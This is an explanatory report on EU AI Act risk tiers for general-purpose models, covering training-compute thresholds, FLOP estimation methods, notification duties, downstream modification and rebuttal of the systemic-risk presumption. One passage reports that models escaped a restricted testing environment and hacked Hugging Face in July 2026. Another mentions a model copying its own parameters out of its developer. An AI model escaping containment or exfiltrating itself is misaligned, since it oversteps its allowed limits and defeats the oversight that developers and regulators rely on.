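# Who decides an AI model's risk tier: designation, self-classification and rebuttal

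## What risk tiers are and who can assign them

A risk tier is a category of AI models to which a law or a company policy attaches a particular set of duties or safeguards. The developer of a model in a low tier may have to do little more than document it. In a high tier, the same developer may have to test the model for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft and report to a regulator when something goes wrong. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and South Korea have created tiers, and several large AI developers have created their own. Tiers exist because the heavy duties are expensive and most models do not warrant them, so somebody has to decide which models do.

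The EU's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, has the most detailed procedure for assigning risk tiers. It has two separate sets of risk categories. One sorts AI systems, meaning finished products, by what people use them for. The *AI Act* overview from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, lists four levels of system risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, to minimal risk. The other set sorts the models inside the products into two tiers. A customer-service chatbot and an exam-scoring tool can run on the same model and be at different system levels without changing the model's tier.

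### The two tiers for general-purpose models

Both model tiers cover general-purpose AI models. Article 3 defines these as models that show significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. A company cannot easily check its own model against this definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rougher test based on training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one calculation on the kind of number that computers use to represent fractions and very large quantities.

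Compute is attractive to regulators because a single figure reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) multiplied by the number of training examples. As a working test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that much compute. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it turns out to do many things well.

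Most general-purpose models stay in the lower tier. The upper tier is for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category that depends on two definitions in Article 3 of the EU AI Act. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The risk must also be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

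The Commission treats "most advanced" as a relative term, so the level of ability a model needs to qualify rises as models improve.

A model can enter the upper tier in two ways under Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once the model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The second is by a Commission decision that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that standard, taking into account criteria listed in an annex. The second route exists partly to cover such models when their training compute is below the threshold.

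The presumption in the first route is rebuttable, meaning that once a simple test is met, the law treats a fact as true unless the affected party shows otherwise. For example, many legal systems presume that a person who has been missing for years is dead, but drop the presumption if the person turns up alive. The side with the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and it loses if that evidence is inconclusive. Here the burden falls on the provider, the Act's word for whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 52 requires the European Commission to reject arguments that the provider has not sufficiently substantiated, so a model above the threshold stays in the upper tier if the evidence about its abilities is inconclusive.

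### What changes in the upper tier

According to the European Commission, Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they trained on. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

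The upper tier adds four more duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full:

- Providers must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether the risks come from developing the model, selling it or using it.
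- They must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattack.

The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that builds its general abilities, and expects providers to keep assessing risk from then until people stop using the model. It also counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, and would do the same if a model copied its own parameters out of the company.

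Developers of open-source models also lose two exemptions when their model enters the upper tier. Below that tier, if a model is released under a free and open-source licence and its parameters, architecture and usage information are public, Article 53(2) exempts its provider from the two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts the provider from appointing an EU representative. The rationale is that openness already supplies much of the transparency that the documentation is meant to provide. Openness reveals little about training data, however, so the copyright policy and the content summary remain compulsory.

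These exemptions don't cover every open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters the public can download. The Commission does not accept a licence as free and open-source if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate licence once a product has more than a certain number of users. Developers who use such licences already have to write the documentation.

For open-weight developers, the lost exemptions are probably a smaller worry than the four additional duties. A company that can afford to train a very large model can produce two sets of documents and appoint a representative without much trouble, but the additional duties are harder to reconcile with giving the model away. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* lists suggested mitigations for systemic risk that include staged access, vetted users, monitoring for misuse, limits on releasing parameters, and "API-only" deployment,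 in which customers send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the model. All of these depend on the developer keeping control of the model, because it cannot vet or monitor strangers who have already downloaded the weights. Article 55 does not forbid an open release, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says open-source models can be in the upper tier, but their developers have to show that they have mitigated the risks by some other means. This gives them a strong reason to contest the classification or to stay below the threshold.

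### Who decides in the EU, and since when

The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models, and it makes the decisions on tiers. Its AI Office does the work. Under Article 3(47), a reference to the AI Office in the Act is a reference to the Commission, so a tier decision written by the Office is legally a decision of the Commission.

The EU's AI Office has a small team. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission had asked for 38 more. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to basing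 its enforcement on them.

The duties of both tiers began to apply on 2 August 2025. From the same day, the Commission could take decisions under Article 52, which include accepting or rejecting a provider's arguments and designating a model. Its enforcement powers began a year later, so until then it could put a model in the upper tier but could not fine a provider that ignored the upper tier's duties.

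That gap closed on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand information, access models to evaluate them, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model recalled from the market. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and that providers of models in the upper tier got extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

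Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension may also cover later versions of those models, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it applies the 2027 deadline throughout that lifecycle. On that reading, a provider that released a model in spring 2025 and kept training it into 2026 still has the later deadline for the improved version.

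### Three ways to assign a tier

A tier can come from a measurable rule, an authority's decision or the developer's own judgement. The AI Act combines the first two. Safety frameworks rely on the third. In these frameworks, a developer commits in writing to stronger safeguards once its models reach certain levels of dangerous ability. The developer decides which of the framework's tiers a model belongs in, and that decision does not change the model's tier under the Act.

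Whoever assigns the tier can set it too high or too low. If it is too high, the provider pays for tests and reports that reduce little risk, the regulator assigns scarce staff to a harmless product, and an open-weight developer may decide not to release something useful. If it is too low, a dangerous model reaches the public without the tests, and nobody has a duty to report what happens next. The second mistake is especially hard to fix for open-weight models, because the Commission can order a model off the market but cannot collect the copies people have already downloaded.

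A compute rule is easy to apply and hard to dispute. Developers can also tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, which gives them time to prepare. But the rule measures the computing power used in training rather than the danger of the model's outputs. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says a capable model may fall below the threshold, since the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly built its language model with more limited access to computing power. The firm adds that many models that have passed the threshold, or may yet pass it, are far smaller than the best-known ones, and that their developers face higher compliance costs that make it harder to compete.

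An authority can consider more than one measure, such as test results and how many people use a model, but it has to notice the model first. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate its few enforcement staff on the handful of providers with the most capable models. That is sensible for an office of this size, but the model it is most likely to miss is then a surprisingly strong one from a company nobody was watching. Officials may also place safe models in too high a tier, since they can expect more blame for missing a dangerous model than for burdening a safe one.

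The developer knows the most about its model because it has the test results before anyone else and knows what the tests left out. But it also has to meet the requirements of a higher tier, which gives it a reason to interpret ambiguous results as supporting a lower one. Developers do sometimes place a model too high, usually as a deliberate precaution when tests cannot rule out the higher tier.

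Suppose a company trains a model, Heron, with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and plans to release the weights under an open-source licence. Heron is about as good as the world's best models at finding software flaws, but unremarkable at biology. Under the compute rule, Heron falls in the lower tier and keeps the open-source exemptions. The company's own framework assigns tiers separately for each danger, so the company applies stronger safeguards against cyberattacks and ordinary ones for everything else. From the same test results, the Commission might conclude that Heron's capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models and designate it. All four additional duties would then apply, and Heron would lose the exemptions.

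The three answers differ because each is based on a different test, and none involves a factual mistake. The rule uses the amount of computation that went into Heron. The company assessed particular dangers one at a time, while the Commission compared Heron with the best models available. Under EU law, the Commission's answer prevails, and the company's framework does not affect the model's legal tier.

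Suppose the company had spent twice as much on a training run that went badly, and ended up with the same Heron, trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would have the same capabilities, but the law would presume that it belongs in the upper tier, and the company would have to produce evidence that it does not.

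## Counting training compute and notifying the Commission

The provider starts the EU procedure, usually before the model exists. Article 52(1) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's cumulative training compute exceeding 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in Article 51(2). If the provider knows earlier that the model will pass the threshold, the two weeks start then.

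Providers will normally know earlier, because training runs of this size are expensive and companies plan them in detail. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. In the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, lawmakers point out that companies have to allocate computing resources in advance.

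### From estimate to notification

Under paragraph 31 of the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the provider estimates the model's total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be months before there is a finished model to test. If the estimate is under the threshold, the provider must keep checking it against the compute actually used and any new plans, and notify the Commission if the forecast rises above the threshold.

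This monitoring continues after release, because a provider's own upgrades add to the same model's total. Heron, the imaginary open-weight model from the previous section, took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If its developer released an upgrade that took another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, Heron would stay below the threshold. A second upgrade of the same size would bring the total to 1.04 × 10^25, and the developer would have to notify the Commission once it had planned that upgrade. By then the public would already have copies of the earlier versions. The preamble calls early notice especially important for models that a provider plans to release as open source, because some safety measures are harder to put in place after release.

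The notification can be short. Under paragraph 32, the provider should give its compute estimate in FLOP to two significant figures (the Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25) and describe how it arrived at the figure, including any approximations it made where precise information was missing. The provider may also attach arguments that the model does not belong in the upper tier despite its compute. For filing, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* only tells providers to contact the AI Office.

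Article 52 contains no waiting period, so a provider that has notified the Commission can continue training without waiting for a reply. The model enters the upper tier when it meets the legal condition. For most large models, this will happen during training, when cumulative compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The duty to notify can begin well before the upper-tier duties do.

### Two ways to estimate compute

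An annex to the guidelines describes two methods of estimating training compute, and providers may use another if it is accurate enough. According to its *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025), the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, coordinated a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025. Their work informed the guidelines, and one of their six reports is about training compute thresholds.

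The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is how long they run, in seconds, H is each chip's theoretical peak in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieve. U is always below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

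In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trained a language model for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 50 percent utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10,000 of these chips would reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold in about 23 days.

The architecture-based method starts from the model. In its general form, the provider multiplies the number of passes that the training data makes through the model by the number of operations in each pass. For many language models there is a shortcut:

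C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model processes as single units. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The Commission applies the shortcut to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

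The Commission offers this shortcut only for some large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Multiplying by the total number of parameters would overstate such a model's compute, so its provider has to use the general form and count the operations in a pass.

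The shortcut also leaves out the compute used to relate each token to all the others in a long text. A footnote requires the number of parameters to be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens the model can take in at once, which is meant to exclude models for which this omission matters. For a model that takes in a million tokens, one twelfth is about 83,000. Any modern language model has far more parameters than that, so the condition excludes none of them. A provider that trains on very long texts could therefore use the shortcut and underestimate its training compute.

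Whichever method the provider uses, every operation counts the same at any numerical precision. Lower precision makes training faster and cheaper but does not reduce the count.

### What goes into the total

Under the general rule in paragraph 119, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training and fine-tuning. It also includes generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model, unless that data is publicly accessible. Discarded samples count too. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all 100 to find those 10.

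Providers must also count the compute behind any existing weights they build into a new model, whether they merge several models or start training from an old one. Without this rule, a company could split one large training run into several smaller ones, merge the results and stay below the threshold.

Providers may leave out compute used for:

- training a parent model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one;
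- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since a provider may be unable to tell it from other public data;
- evaluations and adversarial testing, which measure the model without improving it;
- research that helps only through what the staff learn from it, including failed experiments in generating synthetic data;
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training;
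- repeating calculations to save memory.

It is sometimes hard to decide which compute counts. A company that rejects 99 percent of a batch of synthetic data and trains on the rest has to count the compute used to generate the whole batch. If it rejects the entire batch as a failed experiment, it counts none of that compute.

### A model close to the threshold

Suppose a company plans a dense language model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, all of them collected from existing text. By the shortcut, training will take

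6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is below the threshold, so the company does not have to notify. A few weeks later it decides to replace a third of the text with synthetic text, which it will keep private. A model with 405 billion parameters will generate the 5 trillion tokens. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, because nothing adjusts the parameters, so this adds

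2 × (405 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

The total is now about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which the company would report as 1.0 × 10^25. The planned model's size and number of training tokens haven't changed, but the company has two weeks to notify the Commission.

Paragraph 123 requires the compute estimate to be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 percent of the reported amount. The Commission allows this margin because some inputs are uncertain, especially before training is complete. If a provider reports 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25, so it could fall on either side of the threshold.

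The margin doesn't move the threshold, though. Under paragraph 31 the duty to notify depends on the estimate itself, so a company whose estimate reaches the threshold must notify even though the true figure may be lower. By the same logic, a company with an honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not yet have to notify, although its model may really take 1.17 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leaves some doubt about which side of the threshold the model is on. Providers have to document their assumptions and uncertainties, so the Commission at least has something to examine if it later doubts the estimate.

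Small decisions about data can matter more than the error margin. If the company generated 10 trillion synthetic tokens and discarded half, the total would rise to 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, and even the bottom of the range would be just above the threshold. If it generated only the 5 trillion and published them, it could leave out the compute used to generate them. The total would drop back to 6.3 × 10^24, and even the top of the range, 8.2 × 10^24, would be below the threshold.

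The second result is strange because the Commission's reason for excluding public synthetic data makes most sense for data that other people have generated and posted online, but its wording also covers data that a provider generated and published itself. A company near the threshold could therefore stay in the lower tier by publishing its synthetic training data, though its competitors would then have the 5 trillion tokens it had paid to produce.

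### When someone else modifies the model

The AI Act's definitions don't make clear when a company that further trains an existing model, known as a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of a new model. In paragraph 62 of its guidelines, the European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under paragraph 63, a modifier counts as a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. The guidelines' cross-references wrongly place this test in paragraph 60.

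The test is relative because training on the same amount of new data takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters. A fixed limit would therefore cover minor changes to large models but miss major changes to small ones.

For Heron, one third is about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier may not know the original figure, however, and may have no way to estimate it. Paragraph 64 supplies fallback values for this case:

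| Original model's tier | Limit if the original compute is known | Fallback if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier | One third of the original compute | One third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Lower tier | One third of the original compute | One third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The fallback limit can be much stricter than the real one. If Heron's developer kept the model's training compute secret, a modifier would become a provider at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, one eightieth of the limit that would apply if the modifier knew the figure. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask for the training compute before they start.

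The provider of a modified lower-tier model has fairly light duties, because the documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content only have to cover the modification. But if the original model is in the upper tier, the law presumes under paragraphs 70 and 71 that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the upper-tier duties, even if its own training run was far below 10^25 FLOP. For example, if the original model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modification that took slightly more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP would trigger these duties.

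The original provider cannot use the one-third rule to treat its own upgrade as a new model with a fresh compute count. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the consultation draft of the guidelines had allowed for a provider's own modifications to create a new model. The final version applies the test only to other companies. Sometimes it is unclear who is modifying the model, for instance when a customer fine-tunes it on the original provider's servers. The Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

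The Commission concedes that few modifications currently exceed the one-third threshold and says the rule is mainly forward-looking. A more serious problem is that the threshold measures the size of a modification, not its effect. A short training run that undid much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests would count as a minor change, although it might matter more for safety than a huge run that taught the model ten more languages.

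Under the one-third rule, a modified model can also cross the 10^25 threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose a company starts from Heron's weights and adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The compute used to train the existing weights counts, so the modified model's cumulative total is 1.05 × 10^25. But the company used less than a third of Heron's original compute, so on the numerical test it is not a provider and does not have to notify. Heron's own developer does not have to notify either, because it has not crossed the threshold. If the company had added 3 × 10^24 FLOP instead, it would have become the provider of a model above the threshold and would have had to notify within two weeks.

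This gap exists whenever the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission presents the one-third test only as an indication, so it could still argue that a particular modification changed the model significantly. The modifier could cite the published one-third figure in response.

### Where the count fails

Distillation is probably the largest gap in the counting method. In the worked example, if the developer of the 405-billion-parameter model had trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the training would have taken about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. None of that counts towards the 70-billion-parameter model that learns from its output. Of the larger model's compute, the company has to count only what it uses to generate the private synthetic text, and it may not need much text. If it generated 500 billion synthetic tokens instead of 5 trillion, generation would take about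 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP and the total would be 6.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The smaller model could still gain much of the larger one's ability in the subjects the company chose.

Counting the parent model's training compute would create the opposite problem. A tiny model built to run on a phone would enter the upper tier simply because a very large model had helped to train it. The Commission has chosen to risk missing strong small models instead, and has to rely on its power to designate individual models to catch them.

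LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency gains and reinforcement learning alongside distillation as developments that undermine compute thresholds. Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for succeeding, can add a lot of ability after pre-training. The provider must count this compute, but it may be small compared with the improvement. A model can also perform better if it works through a problem at length before answering, and the compute it uses to answer users is not training compute.

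Even when compute is a good guide to a model's ability, secrecy can make compute hard to estimate. The European Commission illustrates its methods with estimates for eight small models. For two of them, it took the chip-hours from the model card, a document in which the developer describes the model, and assumed that the chips ran at 50 percent of their peak. If they actually ran at 35 percent, the true figures would be 30 percent below the estimates, which is the largest error the Commission allows. But if a developer publishes neither its chip-hours nor its parameter and token counts, an outsider has nothing reliable to put into either formula.

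The Commission therefore depends on the provider's own figure. A provider that wants to stay in the lower tier can choose between methods, pick a low utilisation rate or decide that a batch of data was a failed experiment. This freedom matters for models near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, especially for open-weight developers, who lose exemptions if they cross it. It hardly matters for the companies with the largest training runs, because no defensible choice would bring a model that took 10^26 FLOP below the threshold.

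The Commission can demand information from a provider whose compute figure looks wrong, and it can designate a model if the provider failed to notify. It first needs a reason to suspect a problem, which might come from inside the company. The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and the Commission promises to treat their reports confidentially. An engineer who has seen a training run's records would know whether the official estimate was plausible.

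Checking such a report takes expertise. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the AI safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Such backgrounds are useful for many of the office's tasks, but they differ from experience running very large training jobs.

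The notification duty is harder to apply to models that a company has not decided to release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission wants early notice, and paragraph 115 refers to models that providers are training "with a view to placing the model on the market". A company that trained a very large model without a firm plan to sell it could argue that it did not have to notify the Commission yet. That argument would fail if the company used the model for internal work essential to a service it sold in the EU, because the Commission counts such use as placing the model on the market. Orrick observes that the Commission had promised to clarify how the obligations apply during development, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation.

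*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Enforcement was unclear because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. The AI Office would at least know that such a model was coming if the developer notified it before training, but the developer would first have to accept that it had a duty to notify.

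### Notifications so far

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of upper-tier models is published and kept up to date, subject to protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. It sets no deadline for the first version. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or said how many notifications it has received.

Under paragraph 115, providers that were training or planning an upper-tier model on 2 August 2025, and meant to release it after that date, had two weeks to notify the Commission. Providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission may not yet have received notifications for some well-known models above the threshold.

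The AI Office has some idea of which providers are in the upper tier, since it sent them extra questions in August 2026. It could have learned this from notifications, its own research or talks with the companies. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, describes the office's approach before that month as very cooperative. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers when those are not enough.

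Private discussions may well produce better estimates than a form would, because officials can ask about difficult cases such as discarded data, but they give the public very little information. Until the list is published, an outsider who suspects that a model is above 10^25 FLOP cannot tell whether its provider notified the Commission, estimated a lower figure, or persuaded the Commission that the model belongs in the lower tier anyway.

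## Rebutting the presumption of systemic risk

A provider that notifies the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP can argue in the same filing that the model does not belong in the upper tier. Article 52(2) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

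A provider can rebut the presumption by arguing either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute used to train it, or that the model has those capabilities but still presents no systemic risk. The European Commission's FAQ allows both arguments, but the 2025 guidelines make the second very hard to win.

Most of the detail comes from paragraphs 33 to 42 of those guidelines. According to Orrick, the consultation draft did not cover this part of the procedure in detail, so companies had little to comment on before the Commission finalized it.

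### Filing with the notification

Article 52(2) allows the provider to present its arguments "with its notification", and Article 52 mentions no later opportunity. That leaves the provider two weeks at most, so it needs to start collecting evidence before it settles its training plan. It also has to contact the AI Office, and the European Commission requires it to send its documents through EU SEND, a secure platform.

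The early deadline is a problem for companies whose training runs go badly. The version of Heron that took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train turned out no better than the one trained with less compute. Its developer would have had to notify the Commission before the run began, when it still expected a much stronger model and may have seen no reason to contest the tier. The disappointing results would arrive months later, and the guidelines don't explain whether the developer could then add arguments to its notification. The AI Office might agree to look at them, but the developer would have no clear right to a decision.

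### The evidence

The provider bears the burden of proof, so paragraph 35 of the European Commission's guidelines asks it to submit what it knows at the time of notification about the model's achieved or expected capabilities. This includes results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. If the model does not exist yet, the provider can submit forecast scores. For example, it can use a scaling analysis, in which it trains small versions of the model and extends the trend in their scores to the full size.

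Suppose a company plans a language model, Plover, that will take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It chooses a benchmark of programming problems on which the best available models solve 85 percent, and tests three small versions of Plover:

| Training compute | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 22% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 31% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 40% |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points. The full run will use 12 times as much compute as the largest small version, and the base-10 logarithm of 12 is about 1.08, so the forecast for Plover is

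40 + 9 × 1.08 ≈ 50 percent.

If the trend continued, the company would need 10^29 FLOP to reach 85 percent, which is more than 8,000 times Plover's budget.

Forecasts like this can be badly wrong. Scores on many benchmarks rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100 percent, so a straight line through three early points may underestimate later scores. Reinforcement learning after pre-training could also add abilities that the small versions never showed. Lawmakers conceded in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models*, that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

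The Commission therefore strongly advises providers to include any other information relevant to the model's abilities. Its list covers the model's architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, how data was selected and processed, training techniques, input and output types, the tools the model will use, and its context length (how much text it can take in at once). These details help officials judge whether a low forecast is believable. If the company planned to connect Plover to a web browser and let it run its own code, a score from a test without those tools would understate what customers could do with it.

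A company that wants to leave the upper tier also has a reason to score badly. It can lower its score without falsifying anything by choosing a benchmark that doesn't suit its model, allowing few attempts at each problem or stopping the tests early. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that providers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy to make such choices visible.

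The Commission can check some of this itself, because it can demand information and, once the model exists, access to test it. It can fine a provider for refusing that access or for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to an information request, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. These powers are less useful before the model is built, because officials can examine the small versions and the forecasting method but cannot test the finished model.

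### From filing to decision

Under paragraph 36, the Commission assesses the provider's arguments and accepts or rejects them. If it intends to reject them, it must first send the provider a draft decision letter, so that the provider can respond before the decision becomes final. The provider also has a right of access to its case file. Both rights come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration. The final decision must include reasons either way.

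Access to the file is limited because the Commission must also protect confidential information and business secrets. This could matter a lot in a dispute about how one model compares with its competitors. If a rival had given the AI Office unpublished test results, Plover's developer might learn that its model was too close to the best ones without seeing the scores behind that conclusion.

Competitors, customers and outside researchers have no role in the Article 52 procedure. If a provider files a weak rebuttal, only the Commission's staff and advisers can find its flaws.

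Article 52 also sets no deadline for the decision. The Charter entitles the provider to a decision within a reasonable time, but what counts as reasonable depends on the case. Delay mostly hurts the provider, which must carry out the upper-tier duties while it waits. Developers often replace their models within about a year, so a decision that took that long could be of little use.

### How strong the arguments must be

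When a provider argues that its model is too weak, the Commission asks under paragraph 37 whether the provider has presented sufficiently substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The provider does not have to prove the presumption false, but "manifestly" means that the doubt has to be obvious from the evidence. A provider that needs a long and close argument about test methods will probably lose.

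Article 52 requires the provider to "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks, and does not use the word "manifestly". The guidelines do not bind providers, so a company whose rebuttal was rejected could still argue in court that the Commission had applied the wrong standard. EU lawmakers used very similar wording in the Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms, and disputes under that law are the best available guide to what the wording means.

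Plover has a fairly good case under this standard, because it would still be well behind the best models even if its forecast were off by 20 points. A model with a forecast of 80 percent would have a poor case even if its developer's calculations were all correct.

Under paragraph 39, the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the compute threshold when it assesses a rebuttal. Plover exceeds the threshold by 20 percent. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be at ten times the threshold, and its provider would need much stronger evidence that the model is weak. This is a reasonable way to use compute as evidence, but it makes rebuttal harder for a provider whose whole argument is that compute was a bad guide to its model, because a company that wasted an enormous amount of compute on a poor model would face more suspicion than one that wasted a little.

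### A moving comparison

The bar for high-impact capabilities rises as models improve, so the date of the comparison matters. Under paragraph 39, the Commission compares the provider's model with the most advanced models at the time of notification.

This timing works against providers that notify early, as the law requires. Plover's developer files before training starts, so the Commission compares a forecast of the finished model with the best models on the filing date. By the time Plover is released, the best models might solve 95 percent of the programming problems. Under the paragraph, the developer cannot count the progress its rivals will make in the meantime in its favor.

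As the leading models improve, more of the models above the fixed compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP will be far behind them, and their providers will have sound reasons to contest the presumption. Article 52(2) treats a successful rebuttal as exceptional, but successful rebuttals could become routine if the threshold stayed unchanged for long enough.

Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how many models count as the "most advanced", or how close to them a model must be. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the comparison is a mistake. They describe a "moving target problem", in which older models lose their systemic-risk status when newer ones appear, even though the older models' risks and uses have not changed. They add that when progress stalls, it becomes entirely unclear which models are the most advanced.

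Their first criticism is convincing as a point about risk, since a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack last year can still do so today. But the Commission's approach has a practical defence, because the AI Office has few staff and people have had the least time to understand or prepare for the newest abilities. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may limit the heavy duties to certain models for such practical reasons. They want the Act to state those reasons openly and stop defining systemic risk as something that only the most advanced models can create.

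The definition of high-impact capabilities also leaves unclear whether an uneven model such as Heron has to match the best models in general or only in one important area. If Heron's developer had to rebut the presumption for the 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP version, it could list many benchmarks on which the model was far behind. The Commission would probably still reject the rebuttal, because Heron's one strength, finding software flaws, makes cyberattacks easier.

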